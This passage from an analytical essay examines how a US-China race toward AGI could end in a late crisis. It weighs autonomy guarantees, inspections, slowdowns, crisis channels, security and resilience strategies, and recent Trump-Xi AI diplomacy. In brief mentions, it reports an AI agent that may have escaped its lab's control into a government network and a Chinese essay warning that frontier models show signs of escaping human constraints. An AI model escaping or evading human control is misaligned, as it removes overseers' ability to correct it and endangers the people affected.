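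*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) explicitly does not claim that the models' behaviour directly mirrors that of human leaders or states. Findings from such simulations would matter more if governments relied on the models for advice, because a tendency to escalate could then cause a crisis whether or not people share it.

### Where the exercises agree, and what games can show

The exercises with several sides agree most about the early moves. Players of Intelligence Rising use theft and sabotage long before military force, and so do the governments in *AI 2027*. The role-plays MIRI described fit this pattern. The exercises agree much less about whether the runner-up then uses force. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw the runner-up attack in quite a few games, some AI Futures players saw a cautious China, and the RAND advisers' positions ranged from confrontation to partnership.

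More runs of the same exercises would not turn these impressions into probabilities. If the true chance of an attack in each run were 39 per cent, six runs would still all pass without one about 5 per cent of the time, so six peaceful runs could not rule out a fairly high rate. With only four peaceful runs, even a rate of 53 per cent would be hard to exclude. Hundreds of runs would narrow the range, but only for those players under those rules. League and Dawson add that games, unlike reality, give players a strong bias towards action. Players who have given up an afternoon to take part want to do something, even in situations where a real president could often wait.

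Games are better at revealing possibilities that nobody had considered. Schelling, who took part in many of them, observed that no one, however clever, can list the things that would never occur to him. In a game, an opponent can raise them. Smith and colleagues similarly argue in defense of their exercises that a game helps when people do not yet know which factors in a problem matter or how they are related.

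*How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) recalls a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A single run like this is enough to show that well-informed people on both sides can misread each other without noticing, though not how often governments do so. Robot Insurgency had no Chinese team to respond to its players, so they could not have learned whether their own signals would be misread.

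Supporters of wargames often cite Sigma II, which senior American officials and officers played in September 1964. The game suggested that bombing North Vietnam would not break the country's will to fight, and this proved correct after the United States began a sustained bombing campaign six months later. But people remember Sigma II because it was right, and nobody has kept a comparable record of the games whose warnings proved wrong.

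## Whether agreements and resilience could prevent a late crisis

Knowing that an AI race may end in a crisis won't prevent one, just as a correct warning did not stop the American bombing of North Vietnam. A runner-up has reason to attack if it learns of the leader's bid, expects to end up at the leader's mercy, distrusts the leader's promises, has a means of attack that might work and thinks that waiting would be worse. A good proposal for preventing a crisis removes one of these conditions without strengthening another.

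### Promising that rivals will keep their autonomy

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising came to see a guarantee that states will keep their autonomy if someone else builds AGI first as critical. A government that expects to keep running its own country in that case has much less reason to attack.

But such a promise faces the commitment problem it is meant to solve. In the earlier example, war today was worth 4 to the runner-up. The leader could match this by giving up all of this year's prize and promising a third of every later one. That third would be worth 3.33 next year, so the offer is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.33 = 4 today. Once the leader had AGI, it could keep that third, and the runner-up would be too weak to stop it. The promise is credible only if breaking it would lose the leader more than 3.33 in some other way, and if the leader cannot remove that penalty after it succeeds.

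Nuclear weapons may already provide part of the penalty. If James Fearon is right that AGI cannot disarm a nuclear power, the runner-up can still make an invasion unbearably destructive. The leader could further reassure the runner-up by agreeing not to build large missile defences or track its submarines. But a nuclear threat is a poor deterrent against a rival taking over a country's markets or manipulating its politics, because few governments would risk annihilation over either.

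The two governments could also share control of the decisive system. They might keep it in data centres that either could shut down, or split the model weights so that neither could run the model alone. But running the model requires combining the weights on some set of chips, and a leader that could copy them there would no longer need its partner. Developers might instead train the system to refuse orders to subjugate another country. The runner-up would then have to trust a model whose behaviour even its makers can't fully explain, and the leader could retrain it later.

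Other countries might make a guarantee more believable. Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection on the AGI race, suggests that even a multinational project without China could reassure Beijing if America's allies seemed likely to restrain Washington. He thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well. For example, a leader might supply its rival with useful AI services every month in return for continued access to minerals or markets. This fails if AGI means the leader no longer needs what the rival supplies.

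Mueller also warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments will believe actions over words. If a country promises restraint while racing as fast as it can, its rival will probably notice only the racing. Any guarantee therefore has to be working before the leader is close to success. When players of Intelligence Rising signed hurried treaties near the end, the treaties usually failed.

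### Verified limits on development

Shared control of one system helps little if either side can secretly build another, so most guarantees also need verified limits on development. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same RAND collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because they think inspections would reveal too many military and commercial secrets.

Nuclear inspections are easier to accept than AI inspections because an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's tanks and aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI".

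They would instead have the leading states and companies form an "AI cartel", which would set standards to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Members might run military systems on separate hardware and isolated networks, or give them identifying marks that civilian models lack. Companies could join to win government business or keep access to valuable markets.

Rockets offer a precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, for reasons other than arms control, they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos while space rockets stayed above ground, which let observers tell the two apart.

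A cartel could make it easier to judge an army's drones and missiles, but it would do little about a company training the decisive general model. Such a model has no military features until somebody gives it a military task. A cheater could also omit the identifying mark. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the major powers will reach important milestones at about the same time and that breakthroughs will be fairly visible. A late crisis is most likely when neither assumption holds. Since they wrote, Anthropic has disclosed an unreleased model clearly stronger than its products.

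Inspections don't have to be perfect, though. If the leader would gain a third of the prize by cheating but lose everything by being caught, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection passes one in three. Suppose inspectors visit a random fifth of all declared data centres each month. The table shows their chance of catching a forbidden training run before it finishes.

| Length of the run | Inspectors always recognise it | Inspectors recognise it half the time |
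|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 59% | 34% |
| 2 months | 36% | 19% |
| 1 month | 20% | 10% |

Even mediocre inspectors would be just good enough to deter a four-month run. If better algorithms cut the run to two months, the same inspections would no longer be enough, even though nobody had broken or changed the agreement. The inspections also offer no protection against a run at a site the leader never declared.

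### Pausing or slowing down before the last step

A slower race would give inspectors more time and make the shift in power less abrupt. In the earlier example, the runner-up had no reason to fight when its loss of power came in six yearly steps instead of one.

The most prominent proposals of this kind come from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who in September 2026 called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require the leading laboratories to accept risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A laboratory would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

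The wait would interrupt the process most likely to produce a sudden lead, in which each model speeds up work on its successor. But an American law would not bind Chinese companies. If they carried on at full speed, two 90-day waits or three 60-day waits would use up a six-month American lead. A shorter lead would make China less afraid of permanent defeat, but it would also make sabotage more tempting, because even a brief delay to American work could then put China in front.

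David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford evaluators and legal work more easily than a small one. But the wait would slow the leading companies most, including Anthropic, and a self-interested proposal can still reduce the risk of a crisis.

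A complete pause in training could make the next shift in power more abrupt if companies kept installing chips. Suppose the leader's computing power triples every year and it needs three times today's amount to build AGI. Without a pause, it would reach that amount in a year. After a one-year pause, it would already have enough when training resumed, and its rival would have to worry about that day. An agreement would need to limit new chips as well, or make both sides restart in stages.

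Governments will probably also find it easier to agree to a pause early, as the players of Intelligence Rising did. For the leader, slowing down means giving up an uncertain advantage when AGI is several years away, but a victory that seems close when it is weeks away.

### Talking during a crisis

A communication channel can keep a government from attacking because of a mistake, though it can't remove a real conflict of interest. Suppose Chinese investigators find an American AI agent inside a government network and think it equally likely that Washington ordered the intrusion or that a laboratory lost control of the agent. If an innocent American government would always deny responsibility and a guilty one would deny it nine times in ten, a denial lowers the investigators' estimate of the chance that Washington ordered the intrusion only from 50 to 47 per cent.

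An American warning that arrived before they found the agent would be much more convincing. If an innocent government would send one in 60 per cent of such cases and a guilty government in only 5 per cent, the warning would lower their suspicion to about 8 per cent. The two governments therefore need to talk quickly, which requires companies to tell their own governments quickly. OpenAI took almost three months to tell Australia about its agent's breach.

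In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed threshold for alerts, officials might hesitate to report an embarrassing accident or send so many minor alerts that nobody reads them carefully.

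A crisis channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel for AI crises could fail the same way if a government wanted to show anger or had not yet decided what to say.

### How better security can bring an attack forward

Stronger protection for model weights would make a sudden theft less likely. It would also make pausing safer for the leader, because it could be more confident that nobody had secretly caught up. But the chance of stealing the weights later gives the runner-up a reason to wait, and good security takes that reason away.

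In the example of the commitment problem, suppose the runner-up waits and tries to steal AGI from the leader. It receives the whole of this year's prize, worth 1, whatever happens. If the theft works, the equal split continues and is worth 4.5 from next year on. If it fails, the runner-up gets nothing more. With an 80 per cent chance of success, waiting is worth 1 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 4.6, more than the 4 from war. If the leader's new security cuts that chance to 30 per cent, waiting is worth 2.35, and the runner-up does better by fighting.

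A visible security programme might also make a rival government act sooner. If its spies report that a laboratory will move to a guarded site in six months, they have six months to steal the weights or plant something that will damage later training runs. After that, the government may have only bribery, blackmail or missiles left. Mueller notes that an attacker can pick any weak point that remains, so protecting some parts of an AI industry may achieve little.

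These dangers are a reason to improve security early, years before AGI, when a failed theft would not look like the runner-up's last chance. Late in a race, the leader should combine stronger security with some guarantee of what its rival will still have afterwards. Mueller regards the ability to identify who was behind a cyber attack as clearly desirable, and unlike most defences, it threatens only an attacker.

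### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller start from the possibility that nobody will agree to slow down. Their AGI Rideout strategy, which RAND published in April 2026, is to make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. It is not meant to win the race or slow it. They drew on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

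The strategy would mainly take away the runner-up's means of attack. In the earlier calculations, an open attack was worth making if it delayed the leader by three years, but not if it delayed it by one. Spare data centres, dispersed staff and stocks of replacement parts could cut the delay from three years to one. Resilience is less effective against covert sabotage. If carrying out sabotage lowered the runner-up's payoff by only 0.2, a one-year delay would still leave it 0.25 better off overall. The leader would have to recover within about five months for the sabotage not to be worthwhile.

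An anonymous blog post, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), sets out the strategy's assumptions and several objections. Frelinger and Mueller think a plan is fragile if it relies on the United States reaching AGI first, quickly gaining a lasting monopoly, avoiding preventive attacks and coping with the upheaval at home. In their view, the benefits could spread gradually and a fast follower could catch up. According to the post, they also call Rideout relatively low-cost and propose two new bodies, a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI.

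The post's most serious objection is that a self-improving AI might advance too quickly for anyone to adapt. If a country needs 18 months to counter a new weapon and its rival produces a better one every six months, its defences will always be three generations behind, and resilience would only postpone defeat. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons suggests a limit to how complete that defeat could be, but it does not apply to weapons that do damage short of conquest.

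The post also finds a contradiction in what Frelinger and Mueller expect of intelligence. They doubt that spies can tell when a rival is nearing AGI, yet they want a new centre to spot dangerous military uses of AI in time to counter them. The tasks differ because a weapon usually needs factories and tests that a model in training does not. But cyber weapons need neither, and they are among the most likely products of a lead in AI.

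Beijing might also see the hardening of American data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance. The post also questions whether the cost would be low, because duplicate sites and tighter security take money and engineers away from research, and private companies may resist. By contrast, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience should be central to a competitive national AI strategy. A company might still prefer to spend the money on a larger training run if its competitors were doing so.

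A runner-up attacks because of its own weakness, so resilient American data centres would not make China feel any safer about coming second. China would need its own resilience, including secure communications, a protected economy and a nuclear force it trusted. The United States can't provide these, and many of its officials would see them as a threat. Rideout would do most to stabilise the last stage of the race if both countries adopted it.

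Michael Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", proposed in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, goes some way towards this. It adds a formal commitment by each country not to attack the other's AI projects, the reverse of the threat in MAIM. Mazarr also wants better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind and a society that can keep working through disruption. He concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. His plan also assumes that superintelligence will emerge through many small, uneven steps. If it does, neither side need fear a single decisive moment, and a plan for surviving one is less necessary.

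### Where US-China diplomacy stands

The two governments have started with talks and a communication channel, which require the least trust. Their first official AI talks were in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the delegations a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

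Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such talks. Expectations for the new talks were low. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quotes the analyst Paul Triolo, who thought the first meeting might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

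At their Washington summit in late September, the two presidents established a regular dialogue as well as the channel for incidents, but they did not quite agree on basic terms. The American text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using the Trump administration's name for all AI, while the Chinese text refers to an AI dialogue. The difference matters because an official in Beijing who receives an alert about a "super intelligence incident" needs to know whether it concerns a faulty chatbot or something much worse. Mueller also advises a country that leads the race not to oversell AGI's military potential to a nervous rival, and the American name is unlikely to help it follow that advice.

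On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that he wanted to prevent misunderstandings between them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared test methods could eventually help inspectors, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

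The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they also agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

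Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed not to launch any major military operation without a human being involved. In 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed only on human control of nuclear weapons. The wider agreement could reduce the danger of automated systems starting a war, but it does not specify how much a human has to do, so an officer could meet the requirement by approving a machine's plan in ten seconds. It also does not limit deliberate attacks, which human leaders would order themselves.

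Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports Bessent's view that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that sees its lead as its main protection will be reluctant to accept limits that might shorten it.

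Some Chinese writing suggests a stronger basis for cooperation. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November 2026 essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

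If Chinese leaders share that fear, they have a reason to want mutual restraint even if they distrust American promises. In Root's models, cooperation becomes possible only once both countries take such shared dangers into account. But the same fear could also make Chinese leaders more willing to sabotage an American project that seemed to be getting out of control. An essay in a party journal doesn't establish government policy, and Chinese negotiators have not publicly offered to limit Chinese development in return for American limits.

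Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Brookings lists several unsettled questions about the dialogue, including who should attend, how to treat open-source models and whether to discuss chip controls. Chip controls are an especially awkward topic because China has an obvious reason to ask for more chips in return for cooperation on safety, while American officials see the controls as a way to protect the lead that makes China nervous.
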